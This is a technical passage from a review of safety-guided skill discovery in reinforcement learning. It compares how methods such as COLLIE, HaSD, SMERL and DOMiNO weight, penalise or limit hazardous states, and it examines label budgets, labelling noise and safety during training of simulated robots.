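COLLIE and DoDont multiply the skill discovery reward by a weight, HaSD adds a second term to it, and URSA imposes a limit that every skill has to meet. The source of the safety information hardly restricts which of these forms a method can use. For example, a network trained on preferences could supply a weight, and 40 labelled segments could supply a penalty. But the form affects which routes the objective favours, even when the information about hazards is perfect.

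### One path under three rules

In a simplified example, an agent has 10 steps and earns one point for each unit of progress in the direction of its code z. A straight path gains 10 units but spends 3 steps in a hazard, while a detour avoids the hazard and gains 8 units. The table also includes a narrower hazard that takes 2 steps to cross.

| Rule | Straight path, 3 hazardous steps | Straight path, 2 hazardous steps | Detour |
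|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Weight of 0.23 in the hazard, 1 elsewhere | 7.69 | 8.46 | 8 |
| Penalty of 0.8 per hazardous step | 7.6 | 8.4 | 8 |
| Penalty of 1.5 per hazardous step | 5.5 | 7 | 8 |
| Limit of zero hazardous steps | ruled out | ruled out | 8 |

With a weight of 0.23, the three hazardous steps together earn 0.69 instead of 3, so the straight path scores lower than the detour. With the same weight, the straight path scores higher when the hazard is only two steps wide. This is a problem because narrow hazards aren't necessarily milder, as when a robot can walk off a ledge in one step.

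A penalty of α per hazardous step reduces the straight path's score to 10 − 3α for the wider hazard and 10 − 2α for the narrower one. The detour scores higher if α is above 2/3 in the first case and above 1 in the second. A fixed penalty therefore also discourages short crossings less than long ones, but the designer can always raise it until the detour scores higher.

Under a limit of zero hazardous steps, an agent that can find the detour will take it, however much reward the straight path gives. An agent that hasn't yet found the detour may stand still instead, since that also meets the limit.

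Published methods usually apply their limits to an average, which makes the limits less strict. Suppose the limit allows an average of one hazardous step per episode. The agent can then cross the wider hazard in a third of its episodes and take the detour in the rest, for an average score of 8.67. A Lagrange multiplier would settle near 2/3, because both paths score the same at that penalty. Enforcing a limit this way amounts to adding a penalty and adjusting its size automatically during training.

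### A weight never makes a hazard cost anything

Lowering the weight doesn't stop the agent from crossing narrow hazards. With two hazardous steps and a weight w, the straight path earns 8 + 2w, which is more than the detour's 8 for every positive w. With one hazardous step, the straight path earns at least 9. COLLIE's formula keeps w above zero, so forward progress through a hazard always adds to the score, and the agent avoids hazards only when it could earn more elsewhere in the same time.

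A robot that stops inside a hazard makes no progress, so it earns zero reward, the same as if it had stopped on safe ground. With an added penalty, it would lose α at every step until it left. This difference matters for hazards such as heat or radiation, where harm accumulates over time.

The weight also reduces the penalty for moving backwards through a hazard. Suppose a robot walks 5 units forward on safe ground and returns to its starting point through a hazard with a weight of 0.23. It gains 5 points on the way out and loses only 1.15 on the way back, so it earns 3.85 for ending where it started. Walking the same distance forward on safe ground would earn 10, so the loop is attractive only when the robot runs out of safe ground ahead of it. That could happen in Ant Range, where everything outside a circle counts as bad. The reward allows such loops, though Luan and colleagues don't report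 any.

Weights need less tuning than penalties. A weight of 0.23 removes 77% of the reward in a hazard whether a typical step earns 1 point or 100, while a penalty of 1 would remove all of the reward in the first case and only 1% in the second. Kim, Lee and colleagues explain DoDont's results in roughly this way, arguing that multiplication directly controls the influence of METRA's reward.

Weights therefore work better for preferences about where a robot should spend its time than for serious hazards. If entering an area even once could destroy the robot or injure someone, the objective needs either a penalty that outweighs the gain from any shortcut through it or a limit on entering it.

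### Experiments on adding and multiplying

Two groups have directly compared adding and multiplying. Kim, Lee and colleagues added the classifier's output to METRA's reward in their Cheetah environment, where the left half is hazardous. They tried several coefficients, but none worked as well as multiplying. They acknowledge that careful tuning might close the gap.

Luan and colleagues replaced COLLIE's reward with

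r = (φ(s') − φ(s))·z + w(s)

On Ant North, average safe state coverage fell from 1,333.2 to 1,160.8, with standard deviations of 129.1 and 157.7, so the difference could be mostly noise. On Ant Hole it fell from 1,149.2 to 354.4, which is far too large to be noise. Luan and colleagues think the results confirm that multiplication fits their theory better.

But the added term was tested only with an untuned coefficient of 1 on w(s), which doesn't settle the matter. In the path example, it gives 17.69 for the straight path with three hazardous steps and 18 for the detour. The gap of 0.31 is the same as with multiplication, so the two rules would choose the same path. The large difference on Ant Hole must therefore come from situations the example leaves out.

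If the safety term is added to the reward, the robot may stop in front of a hole, because it keeps earning about 1 point per step for being on safe ground. Walking into the hole would replace that point with at most 1 point of progress, which is METRA's limit, so the robot gains nothing until it reaches the far side. If the safety term multiplies the reward instead, stopping earns nothing, and the robot has a strong reason to look for a way past.

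The layout of Ant Hole fits this explanation. The four holes surround the starting point, with gaps of only about 4.3 units between neighbouring holes. The safe ground inside this ring covers about 350 cells, close to the additive version's score of 354.4, so the robot may have mostly stayed inside. The match could also be a coincidence, since the score varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 177.8) and Luan and colleagues don't give a safe state ratio for this version. If the explanation is right, a smaller coefficient might let the robot leave the ring, which would be easy to test by trying three or four values.

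### What α-HaSD's curves measure

α-HaSD is also additive, and because its policy takes α as an input, one trained agent can produce a whole series of skill sets. Hussonnois and colleagues plotted each set as a point. Its height is the number of cells that the skills visited, using squares 0.1 units wide, and its horizontal position is the average score that the skills earned under the simulated labeller's true reward. They call this score alignment, and they rescaled both measures so that methods could share a plot.

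They then marked the approximate Pareto front, the set of points that no other point beats on both measures. Along this front, a user can gain alignment only by giving up coverage.

In the two-dimensional room, the points for α-HaSD lay on or near the front across a wide range of trade-offs, so training one policy for five values of α didn't seem to reduce quality much. The same pattern held for Point and Racecar in the harder room with simulated robots. The curves for Car, Doggo and Ant show less about the trade-off because LSD barely moved these robots, which left little diversity to lose.

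The front is based only on the tested skill sets, so a point on it matches or beats each of the other methods in the experiment on at least one measure. An untested method might beat it on both.

Alignment in the two-dimensional room also depends only partly on safety. The labeller's rule there rewards distance too, so a set of skills can improve its alignment by travelling further without avoiding any more hazards. The robots' alignment scores depend much more on safety, because their labeller penalises hazards far more heavily. A plot of coverage against the number of hazardous steps would show safety more directly in both rooms.

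### Reward first, diversity second

SMERL reverses the order of priorities. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, developed it to make robots more robust. Their example is a walker who knows several paths through a forest and can take another when the shortest one is blocked. Formally, SMERL maximises the mutual information between paths and codes, on the condition that every skill satisfies

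R(π_z) ≥ R* − ε

where R(π_z) is the total task reward of the skill with code z, R* is the best achievable total, and ε is the loss that the user will accept.

Kumar and colleagues first train an ordinary agent on the task and use its best result as R*. They then train the skills on the task reward, adding DIAYN's diversity reward only for episodes that score within ε of R*. If R* is 100 and ε is 10, an episode that scores 92 receives both rewards, while one that scores 88 receives only the task reward.

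Hussonnois and colleagues used the labeller's reward as SMERL's task reward. SMERL's threshold on that reward may explain why its skills covered much less of the two-dimensional room than HaSD's. The reward favours distance from the start, so any skill that stops halfway falls below a strict threshold. A version of SMERL that learned the reward from preferences also reached high alignment with very low coverage when tested with the Point robot in the room for simulated robots. They didn't test this version on the other four robots.

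Kim, Lee and colleagues had even less success with SMERL when they used DoDont's classifier as the task reward. Agents trained with SMERL or a similar method, DGPO, hardly moved within the safe half of the environment. The cause may be DIAYN's diversity reward rather than the order of priorities. If standing on safe ground already earns a good score, small changes of posture are enough to make the skills distinguishable. Kim, Lee and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Hussonnois and colleagues built their baselines on LSD wherever they could, so their comparison is probably a fairer test of the idea behind SMERL.

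The threshold doesn't guarantee safety either, because a skill can lose the ε points the user allows in any way, including by entering hazards. If the penalty for each hazardous step is 1 point and ε is 10, a skill can take ten such steps and still qualify for the diversity reward. To prevent this, the designer would have to set the penalty for each hazardous step above ε or put a separate limit on hazards.

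DOMiNO (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, 2022) gives the user finer control over the trade-off. Every policy in its set must earn at least a chosen fraction of the best policy's reward, and Lagrange multipliers adjust the balance for each policy during training. If the fraction is 0.9 and the best policy earns 200, every other policy must earn at least 180. One policy trains only on the task reward and provides the estimate of the best result, so DOMiNO doesn't need a separate agent for this.

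To measure diversity, Zahavy and colleagues average features such as joint positions and velocities over all the states that a policy visits. Each policy earns more for moving its average away from that of the nearest other policy. In one version, the user also sets a target distance ℓ₀, and the algorithm multiplies the diversity reward by

1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³

where ℓ is the current distance to the nearest policy. The factor is 0.875 at half the target distance and zero at the target, and it becomes negative beyond that, which pulls the policies back together. A designer can therefore ask for a certain amount of variety instead of as much as possible. When the task was to make a simulated walker stand, DOMiNO found policies that stood on both legs, stood on either leg, spread the legs or stamped, all with high reward.

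Requiring high reward can also make a set of skills more useful. In experiments on damaged robots, Grillotti and colleagues compared URSA with DOMiNiC, a baseline that looks for additional behaviours only after it has achieved a high reward. URSA did better when an upper-leg joint was damaged, but when whole legs failed in simulation, DOMiNiC's few good gaits were more useful than URSA's many varied ones.

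SMERL and DOMiNO both depend on a task reward that distinguishes good behaviour from mediocre, but skill discovery is meant to work without one. Safety is a poor substitute for that reward, because an agent can get a perfect safety score immediately by standing still on safe ground. For an agent with no task, it makes more sense to maximise diversity subject to a safety limit, as URSA does.

### What COLLIE gave up on Ant Hole

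Among COLLIE's tasks that use only bad labels, Ant Hole is the only one where unguided METRA has higher average safe state coverage than COLLIE (1,179.0 against 1,149.2). The difference is small compared with the standard deviations (147.3 for METRA and 127.1 for COLLIE). However, COLLIE has a higher safe state ratio, at 90.6% against METRA's 74.7%.

Together, the two measures give the numbers of safe and unsafe cells. If C is the coverage and p the ratio, the total number of visited cells is C / (2p − 1). These numbers are only rough because they are calculated from averages over five runs.

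| Method | Safe state coverage | Safe state ratio | Safe cells | Unsafe cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | 4.2 | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| METRA | 1,179.0 | 74.7% | 1,780 | 600 |
| DoDont (rebuilt) | 1,132.2 | 83.2% | 1,420 | 290 |
| COLLIE | 1,149.2 | 90.6% | 1,280 | 130 |
| Oracle | 1,295.6 | 98.9% | 1,310 | 15 |

COLLIE visited about 470 fewer unsafe cells than METRA (roughly 78% fewer) and about 500 fewer safe ones (28% fewer). These differences nearly cancel out in safe state coverage, so METRA scores slightly higher, although most people who want a robot to avoid holes would probably prefer COLLIE.

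The ranking depends on how bad an unsafe cell is relative to the value of a safe one. Safe state coverage weights the two equally, but if an unsafe cell counts for more than about 1.06 safe cells, COLLIE beats METRA. If it counts for ten, COLLIE's score falls to about −50 and METRA's to about −4,300, while the oracle still scores more than 1,100. DIAYN then beats COLLIE with a score of 4.2, but its robot hardly leaves the starting point, so it isn't a useful alternative. Somebody who considers the holes that dangerous should probably not use COLLIE's skills as they are.

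The safe state ratio has the opposite weakness, since DIAYN's nearly motionless robot scores higher on it than the oracle does. On Humanoid Hole, three methods scored 100% while covering fewer than ten cells each, and the oracle scored 91.2%.

Even together, the two measures don't show how the robot entered the unsafe cells. COLLIE's total of about 130 unsafe cells could come from shallow steps over the edges of the holes, whose rims total about 300 units, or from five or six skills that each took the robot straight across a hole 24 units wide. Brief contact with the edge might be acceptable for a painted circle, but not for a real hole. Reporting safe and unsafe cells separately, along with the share of episodes in which the robot enters a hazard and the time it spends there, would make these results much easier to judge.

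### The ground behind the holes

With weights based on the true rule, the oracle still visited about 27% fewer safe cells than METRA, nearly the same loss as COLLIE's 28%. Better labels would therefore recover very few of the safe cells COLLIE lost. They would mainly reduce the number of unsafe cells visited, from about 130 to about 15.

Much of the ground that the guided methods miss is probably behind the holes. Luan and colleagues found that COLLIE, the rebuilt DoDont and the oracle all failed to explore these areas, which they call dead zones. METRA can reach them because it walks through the holes. A guided robot would have to go around a hole and then turn in behind it, and nothing in the reward encourages that turn.

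Suppose the latent space matches the floor exactly and z points east, with a hole directly in the robot's path. The best route curves around the edge of the hole. Once the robot is past the widest point, it earns the most by walking due east. Ten steps east earn 10 points, while ten steps diagonally into the space behind the hole earn about 7. The robot therefore keeps going east and doesn't enter that space.

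Skills with slightly different directions don't reach the area behind the hole either. If z points a little north or south of east, the robot passes the hole on that side and keeps moving away in that direction. In this idealised picture, the robot never enters a strip behind the hole that is as wide as the hole, or 24 units on Ant Hole. The effect is large in this task because the holes are close to the start. Each blocks about 74 degrees of the directions the robot can take, so the four together block about 295 of the 360 degrees, and most skills have to bend around a hole.

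Luan and colleagues suspected that two-dimensional codes might be too simple to describe the missing behaviours, so they trained COLLIE with four dimensions, but the areas behind the holes stayed empty. A reward based on progress along z is always highest at an outermost point of the region the robot can reach in the latent space. Adding dimensions to z creates more directions, but the best endpoint for each is still an outermost point. More dimensions would help only if φ used them to map the places behind the holes to outermost points, and that doesn't seem to have happened.

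Luan and colleagues suggest adding a reward for exploration, such as a bonus for states the robot has rarely visited, which would give the robot a reason to turn in behind a hole. But a well-guided robot has also rarely visited the inside of the hole, so the bonus would attract it there too unless the safety rule also applied to the bonus. Multiplying the bonus by w(s) would only weaken the incentive to enter the hole, while a penalty or limit could remove it.

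## How few labels are enough

A weight, penalty or limit can only be as accurate as the human judgements it is based on, and people will give only a limited number of those. Luan and colleagues gave COLLIE 40 labels for most tasks, while Hussonnois and colleagues planned for 1,280 in HaSD's two-dimensional room, although the two numbers are counts of different things.

COLLIE's 40 labels cover up to 800 states, because each is a rating of a 20-state segment. In HaSD, a label is a preference between two 25-step segments, so 40 labels would involve 2,000 states, but none would get its own rating.

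Hussonnois and colleagues did the labelling themselves and needed about an hour for 1,400 preferences and about 20 minutes for 400 of SRSD's category labels, or roughly three seconds for either kind of answer. At that pace, 40 labels take two minutes. The labellers judged still images of the agent's path, though, and videos of a moving robot would take longer. FoG, the method by Yang and colleagues, needs no labels.

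### Ten, twenty and forty labels

Luan and colleagues tested COLLIE with fewer human labels on two tasks. The table gives safe state coverage, with the standard deviation over five training runs.

| Labels | Ant North | Ant Hole |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,333.2 ± 129.1 | 1,149.2 ± 127.1 |
| 20 | 1,035.6 ± 591.5 | 829.6 ± 243.7 |
| 10 | 801.4 ± 654.1 | 766.2 ± 220.4 |

The COLLIE paper concludes that the method follows human intent even with 10 or 20 labels. Its average score on Ant North supports this, since it is higher than unguided METRA's −1,425.8. But the standard deviation rises from 129 to 654, so the results must have varied widely between runs.

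The averages and standard deviations allow a rough reconstruction of the individual runs. With 20 labels, the figures fit four runs at about 1,330 and one at about −150. With 10 labels, they fit three runs at about 1,335 and two at about zero. Other combinations would fit too, but in both cases the good runs come out almost exactly at the 40-label average. Using fewer labels therefore probably makes some runs fail while the others do as well as before, rather than making every run slightly worse. If so, someone who trains a single robot with 10 labels runs a substantial risk of getting a bad set of skills.

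On Ant Hole, the results varied less between runs, and the average fell by a third. Luan and colleagues do not report the safe state ratio for the smaller budgets, so the robot may have entered more holes, covered less safe ground, or both.

A smaller budget may also end labelling earlier. On COLLIE's usual schedule, 10 labels would run out at about round 3,000 of 10,000, so nobody would judge anything the robot learned in the last 70% of training. Spreading the 10 labels over the whole run might work better.

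Luan and colleagues allowed 100 labels for the robots with cameras but didn't compare different budgets there. On Ant, they tested no budget above 40. They tested only one budget on Ant Range, where COLLIE was well behind the oracle and extra labels would probably help most.

Hussonnois and colleagues ran a similar test on HaSD in the two-dimensional room. The skills' alignment fell as the number of preferences fell, and with 40 preferences it was about the same as for unguided LSD. Small budgets hurt SMERL with a learned reward even more. Hussonnois and colleagues attribute this to SMERL optimising the learned reward first, because that reward is poor when there are few labels.

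α-HaSD still offered a range of trade-offs between diversity and alignment on small budgets, but a worse range. Hussonnois and colleagues measured this with the hypervolume, which for two measures is the area under the Pareto front, and it shrank as they cut the budget.

SRSD held up better with few labels. Hussonnois and colleagues tried budgets of 1,400, 400, 100 and 40 labels and scored the skills on downstream tasks without further training. Scores fell as the budget shrank, but even with 40 labels SRSD did better than ComSD, an unguided method.

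These experiments can't show that 10 COLLIE labels are more useful than 40 HaSD preferences, because the methods differ in more than their labels. COLLIE builds on METRA and chooses its questions, while HaSD builds on LSD and draws pairs at random. The results also measure different things, since safe state coverage counts cells on either side of a boundary, while alignment in HaSD's room depends only partly on avoiding hazards. Ranking the two kinds of label would require an experiment that changes only the labels and keeps the robot, skill discovery method and measure the same.

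### Choosing which segments to label

With so few labels, it matters which segments the labeller sees. COLLIE looks for states far from those already labelled. For each state s in a candidate segment, it finds the k nearest labelled states s⁽¹⁾, …, s⁽ᵏ⁾, with k = 5, and computes

H(s) = log(1 + (1/k) · Σ ‖s − s⁽ʲ⁾‖)

A state scores log 3, or about 1.1, if its five nearest labelled states are 2 units away on average, and log 21, or about 3.0, if they are 20 units away on average. A segment's score is the sum of the scores of its 20 states. In each session the algorithm draws 50 segments at random from the stored experience and sends the five with the highest scores to the labeller. In the first session there are no labelled states to compare with, so it picks all five at random.

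Luan and colleagues compared this rule with three others. The first picks segments at random. The second picks the segments with the most uncertain weights, meaning those whose bad, neutral and good shares in the formula for w are close to equal. The third is COLLIE's rule, except that it measures distances in the latent space φ instead of between raw states.

| Selection rule | Ant Hole | Ant North | Ant Range |
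|---|---|---|---|
| Far from labelled states (COLLIE) | 1,149.2 ± 127.1 | 1,333.2 ± 129.1 | 329.8 ± 110.4 |
| Random | 633.8 ± 279.4 | 1,257.8 ± 189.0 | 40.8 ± 130.2 |
| Most uncertain | 1,034.4 ± 468.5 | 1,059.2 ± 79.2 | −79.6 ± 302.9 |
| Far in latent space | 951.4 ± 237.3 | 1,285.4 ± 256.1 | 344.4 ± 53.4 |

Choosing questions at random worked nearly as well as COLLIE's rule on Ant North, but much worse on the other two tasks. On Ant Hole, 40 labels on random questions did no better than the 10 labels in the budget test, so choosing questions carelessly can waste most of a label budget.

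Luan and colleagues claim that COLLIE's rule beats all three alternatives on every task, but the latent-space version has a higher average on Ant Range. They also report COLLIE's Ant Range score as 329.8 in this comparison and 362.2 elsewhere. These differences are well within the noise, so the experiment doesn't show which space is better for measuring distance on that task.

The uncertainty rule works poorly far from the labels, because w depends only on the differences between distances. A state 100 units from the nearest neutral label and 105 from the nearest bad one counts as settled, although both labels are far away. The rule keeps selecting states for labelling on the border between labelled areas and skips regions far from any label.

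COLLIE's own rule could also be improved. It scores all 50 candidates before the session and doesn't rescore them after each pick, so all five labels can go to the same unexplored region. And because it uses raw states, position probably dominates the distances on Ant, where coordinates vary by tens of units and joint angles by a radian or two. This suits tasks that depend on location but gives little help in finding dangerous postures.

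In image classification, Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* that rules that try to cover all the data tend to pick outliers when few labels are available. Their alternative, ProbCover, fixes a radius and picks the points with the most unlabelled neighbours inside it. Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, found on two image collections that choosing labels to reduce the average distance from each point to the nearest labelled one gave better accuracy than choosing them at random. The largest such distance did not consistently predict which selection was better.

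COLLIE's rule doesn't account for how many unlabelled states lie near a candidate, so in principle it could waste labels on outliers. Drawing only 50 random candidates makes this less likely, because a very rare state is seldom among them. But ignoring outliers is also a safety risk. ProbCover leaves sparsely populated regions unlabelled, and a hazard that the robot seldom visits lies in such a region.

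### Labels and comparisons with many categories

Hussonnois and colleagues argue that category labels waste fewer questions than preferences when people care about several kinds of behaviour. A category label is informative whenever the segment is relevant. If a random segment falls in the "irrelevant" category with probability p, its label is informative with probability 1 − p, however many categories there are.

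For preferences, they assume that each question concerns one category chosen in advance, such as "which of these is better running?" The question is informative if the first segment belongs to that category and the second doesn't. They also assume that the segments are independent and that the relevant categories are equally common, so a segment belongs to the chosen category with probability q = (1 − p)/(|C| − 1). The chance of an informative question is then

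q · (1 − q)

which shrinks roughly as 1/|C|. With half of all segments irrelevant and four relevant categories, q is 0.125 and the chance is about 11%, against 50% for a category label. With sixteen relevant categories it is about 3%, and the category label stays at 50%.

The calculation leaves out the case in which only the second segment belongs to the category. Counting it would double the preference figures but wouldn't change how they shrink. More importantly, the number of labels needed still grows with the number of categories, even when the chance per question is constant. With 1,400 labels, half of them irrelevant, each of four categories gets about 175 examples, but each of sixteen gets only about 44. This decline is slower than the decline in informative preferences.

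The assumption of equal frequency is also optimistic. On Hopper, only 2% of randomly chosen segments were relevant, so without SRSD's filter, 1,400 labels would include just 28 useful ones.

The proposition covers only three or more categories, and Hussonnois and colleagues say that category labels aren't needed when there are two. Most safety labelling has two categories, dangerous and safe, but the same reasoning can still be applied. If 10% of segments are dangerous, a random pair contains one dangerous and one safe segment 18% of the time. In the other 82% of comparisons, the labeller compares two safe segments or two dangerous ones, and the answer doesn't show whether they are safe or dangerous. A rating always shows this, and COLLIE can use "neutral" ratings as well as "bad" ones.

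### A bound that assumes unlimited labels

Luan and colleagues support COLLIE with a theorem about its errors. They turn the weight w into a classifier that gives each state the class with the largest share, and they compare its error rate with P, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. P is above zero when the same state can get different ratings, for example because people disagree about it. The theorem states that the classifier's error rate is at most

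2P − 1.5P²

If P is 0.1, the bound is 0.2 − 0.015 = 0.185, so COLLIE's rule would make at most about twice as many errors as the best possible rule.

The proof adapts a result on nearest-neighbour classification that Thomas Cover and Peter Hart published in 1967. The class with the largest share is always the class of the nearest labelled state, so COLLIE's classifier copies that state's label. With unlimited labels, the nearest labelled state is practically identical to the state being classified, so the classifier is wrong when two independent ratings of the same state differ.

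Suppose 90% of ratings for a state are "bad", 5% are "neutral" and 5% are "good". Two independent ratings agree with probability 0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.815, so they differ with probability 0.185. Splitting the remaining 10% evenly maximizes the probability that two ratings differ, so the formula gives an upper bound.

The theorem assumes that the labelled states are independent samples and that the number in every class grows without limit. COLLIE has 40 labels, chooses its segments deliberately, and labels states in runs of 20 that share one rating. The proof also works for distances between raw states, so it doesn't support the claim that φ is a better space for spreading labels. If a program rated every state separately by a fixed rule, P would be zero and the theorem would imply no errors in the limit. With 40 labels, COLLIE still did clearly worse than the oracle on Ant Range.

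Yehuda and colleagues proved a bound that fits the situation better because it holds for any finite set of labels, however chosen. For any radius δ, the error rate of a nearest-neighbour classifier is at most the share of states with no label within δ plus the share of states that have a differently rated state within δ. If these shares are 20% and 5%, the error rate is at most 25%. A larger radius reduces the first share but increases the second. The bound assumes that the labels are correct, which isn't quite true of COLLIE's inherited ratings.

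This bound can't certify a robot in advance, because nobody knows the second share without rating all the states. Some bounds avoid this problem by using only distances, but Equilbey shows that they are informative only under strict conditions. With fixed ratings, even the average distance to the nearest label would have to be smaller than the smallest distance between two differently rated states. A robot at the rim of a hole goes from a neutral state to a bad one in a single step, so that smallest distance is at most one unit in METRA's latent space. Forty segments are far too few to bring the average distance below that over a whole floor. On Equilbey's image collections, the bounds that used no extra labels were never informative.

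A few labels can't be enough without assumptions about how the labels are arranged. *Active Nearest-Neighbor Learning in Metric Spaces* (2016) proves that any learner that obtains labels for fewer than half of the points in a finite set will have an expected error of at least 1/4 for some pattern of labels. For example, if a coin toss makes each of 1,000 floor cells safe or unsafe, 400 labels give no information about the other 600 cells. The learner can only guess those and will get half of them wrong on average, for an error rate of 30%. COLLIE works with few labels because its hazards form a few large regions.

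### Wrong answers

People also mislabel segments, and COLLIE has little protection against these errors. A network trained on many labels can average over a few wrong ones, but COLLIE's weight depends only on the nearest label of each class. If someone mistakenly rates a segment inside a hole "neutral", and the nearest correct "bad" label is 3 units away, a state on the mislabelled path gets a weight of 0.95.

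Luan and colleagues tested errors near the boundary, where people are most likely to be unsure. They assigned "neutral" or "bad" at random within a band around the boundary.

| Width of the band | Ant North | Ant Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no errors) | 1,333.2 ± 129.1 | 362.2 ± 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 1,184.6 ± 124.8 | 369.4 ± 51.7 |
| 1 | 1,084.2 ± 135.8 | 360.8 ± 43.5 |

Luan and colleagues call COLLIE robust to these errors. That's fair for Ant Range, but on Ant North coverage fell by 19% with the wider band. The layout may explain the difference. On Ant North, the two edges of the safe wedge meet where the robot starts, so every skill passes through the band. On Ant Range, the boundary is at least 15 units from the start. Luan and colleagues didn't test mistakes deep inside a hazard, which should do more damage.

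Hussonnois and colleagues tested SRSD with labels changed at random throughout. Its scores fell somewhat when 10% of the labels were wrong. When 50% were wrong, the skills performed much worse without further training, although training on the downstream task still improved them. They also simulated labellers who gave too little weight to the start or the end of a segment. The two biases reduced scores by similar amounts, perhaps because 25-step segments are too short for it to matter which end the labeller neglects.

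Human errors aren't spread evenly, however. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models labellers who make more mistakes when two paths look alike. COLLIE's individual ratings avoid such comparisons, which is one reason Luan and colleagues chose them. But choosing the most uncertain states for people to rate would give them states near the boundary, where individual ratings are also hardest.

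Real preference data can be far noisier than 10%. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human choices contradicted the programmed reward in 60% of cases in one dataset of a simulated hand handling a pen, and in 55% in another. Random choices would contradict it in about 50%. The people may have judged something other than what the reward measures. If so, calling their answers "noise" is misleading, and a simulated labeller built from that reward would be a poor substitute for them.

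### Tests with real people

Luan and colleagues replaced the simulated labeller with people on Ant Range. In each of five runs, people gave 40 labels while looking at two-dimensional plots of the robot's path. Average safe state coverage was 361.4 ± 50.0, compared with 362.2 ± 94.6 for the simulated labeller.

The match is almost perfect, but the task was easy for people. Their instructions were based on the same rule the program used, that the robot must stay inside a certain circle, so they had to read a plot rather than decide what counts as dangerous. The experiment is good evidence that people can supply 40 usable labels for a clear spatial rule, but it doesn't test whether they can recognise dangers nobody wrote down.

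Hussonnois and colleagues used human labels less directly with α-HaSD in the two-dimensional room. They randomly paired segments of paths from earlier runs and gave 1,400 preferences themselves. They then trained a reward model on these preferences and used it in place of a human labeller while training a new agent. The hypervolume was similar to that with the true reward, and they attribute the remaining difference to noise, including errors from the reward model.

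A stand-in can supply any number of answers, so this experiment doesn't show what 1,400 human answers can achieve on their own. People also answered questions only about paths from agents that had already finished training, so they would not have seen any unfamiliar way the new agent found to get hurt.

SRSD's trial was closer to real use. The researchers labelled segments in 12 sessions of about a minute and a half, and training resumed with the new labels after each session. Their interface let them correct earlier labels and add categories up to a preset maximum. But they knew the method and the task well, and even they often disagreed with the simulator.

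These tests suggest that labelling time isn't the main obstacle in simulation. HaSD's robot runs took 24 to 72 hours of computing, while labelling 1,400 preferences took an hour. Going from 40 labels to 400 in COLLIE would take a person perhaps 20 minutes if they judged plots. A user who can spare that time should probably collect more than 40, at least until someone has tested whether the extra labels help. It is more inconvenient to have a person available for every session of a long run.

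### What a simulated labeller leaves out

Simulated labellers make experiments easy to run and repeat, and every budget test above relies on them. But they can only label hazards that a program can define, and in practice those hazards have been common. In Luan and colleagues' tasks, the rarest kind of unsafe cell was in Not-Flip, and it still made up about 11% of the cells unguided METRA visited. A few dozen questions will almost certainly include some about hazards that common.

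A few labels may not be enough to catch rare hazards. Suppose one segment in a thousand shows the robot trapping a cable under its foot. An Ant run of 16 million states contains 800,000 segments of 20 states, so the cable gets trapped about 800 times. COLLIE picks five segments at random and then considers 50 candidates in each of seven more sessions, 355 in all. The chance that at least one of them shows the cable is about 30%, and the selection rule would still have to choose it. SRSD's filter could make this worse, because the predictor may treat a new danger as irrelevant, in which case the labeller never sees it.

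A program also labels consistently, whereas people may disagree. Some users may accept a robot brushing against furniture, and others may not. If a fifth of users would rate such a state differently from the majority, P is 0.2 there, and the bound allows an error rate of 34% even with unlimited labels. More labels don't resolve the disagreement, so somebody has to decide whose judgement counts. Published tests that take their labels from a single rule or a few researchers avoid that decision.

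Finally, a program reads the exact numbers in the state, while people judge what they see on a screen. A path plot shows where the robot went but not how hard it hit the ground, and a robot on its back leaves the same line as an upright one. Video would show the flip, but not an overheating motor or a joint close to breaking. Luan and colleagues used human labellers only on Ant Range, where the plot shows everything that matters. A harder test would have people watch videos of Not-Flip without being told that flips are bad, to see how many object.

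## Safety while the agent learns and when its skills are reused

Most of the scores compared so far come from finished skills, each run on its own. That is only one of three things people can mean when they call a set of skills safe:

- The agent seldom entered unsafe states while it was learning.
- Each finished skill avoids unsafe states when it runs on its own.
- A controller that combines the skills for a new task also avoids unsafe states.

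Safety during training, safety of each learned skill, and safety when switching between skills don't guarantee one another. A robot can fall many times in simulated training and still learn skills that never make it fall. Skills that are safe on their own can become dangerous when a controller switches between them, because one skill may leave the robot in a position that the next was never trained to start from. Falls during training hardly matter in a simulator, but they matter a lot when a physical robot learns in a building with people in it.

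### The first visit comes before the first label

HaSD and COLLIE draw their questions from the agent's stored experience, so people can rate a hazard only after the agent has been in it. However, someone might rate a near miss as bad, and COLLIE would then spread that rating to the nearby hazard. A reward model might also generalise from one hazard to a similar one, though probably not to an entirely new kind.

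The labelled segments contain few unsafe visits, but the agent takes many more steps before the first question and between sessions. The table converts these steps into time on a physical robot, assuming 20 steps per second, the rate URSA used on its real robot.

| Method | Steps before the first label | Time | Steps between sessions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaSD, simulated robots | 150,000 | 2 hours | 50,000 | 42 minutes |
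| COLLIE, Ant | 3,200,000 | 44 hours | 1,600,000 | 22 hours |

An agent that explores widely before it first asks for labels also enters more hazards. On Ant North, three quarters of all directions lead out of the permitted wedge. If the robot explored all directions evenly, it would take about 2.4 million steps outside the wedge before anyone labelled anything. Later, it could discover a hazard just after one labelling session and keep returning to it for 1.6 million steps before the next.

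Neither Hussonnois and colleagues nor Luan and colleagues report how often their agents entered unsafe states during training. Luan and colleagues nonetheless describe COLLIE as avoiding hazardous exploration. These states would be easy to count, because the program that simulates the labeller can check every state. Without that count, the results are evidence only about the finished skills.

Written constraints reduce this problem but don't remove it. Kim, Kwon and colleagues gave their safety critic a complete rule for what counts as unsafe, but it still had to observe violations to learn which actions lead to them.

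### Asking about imagined behaviour

An older line of work tried to ask people about hazards before the agent reached them. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed a method called ReQueST, which shows people imagined behaviour instead of real behaviour. It has three stages:

1. The agent acts at random, and a network learns from this experience to predict what each action will do.
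2. The algorithm uses this model to generate imagined trajectories. A person labels each step good, neutral or unsafe, and an ensemble of four classifiers learns from the labels.
3. A new agent plans its actions with the same model, using rewards based on the classifiers' predictions.

To choose a trajectory τ for labelling, ReQueST maximises

J(τ) + λ·log p(τ)

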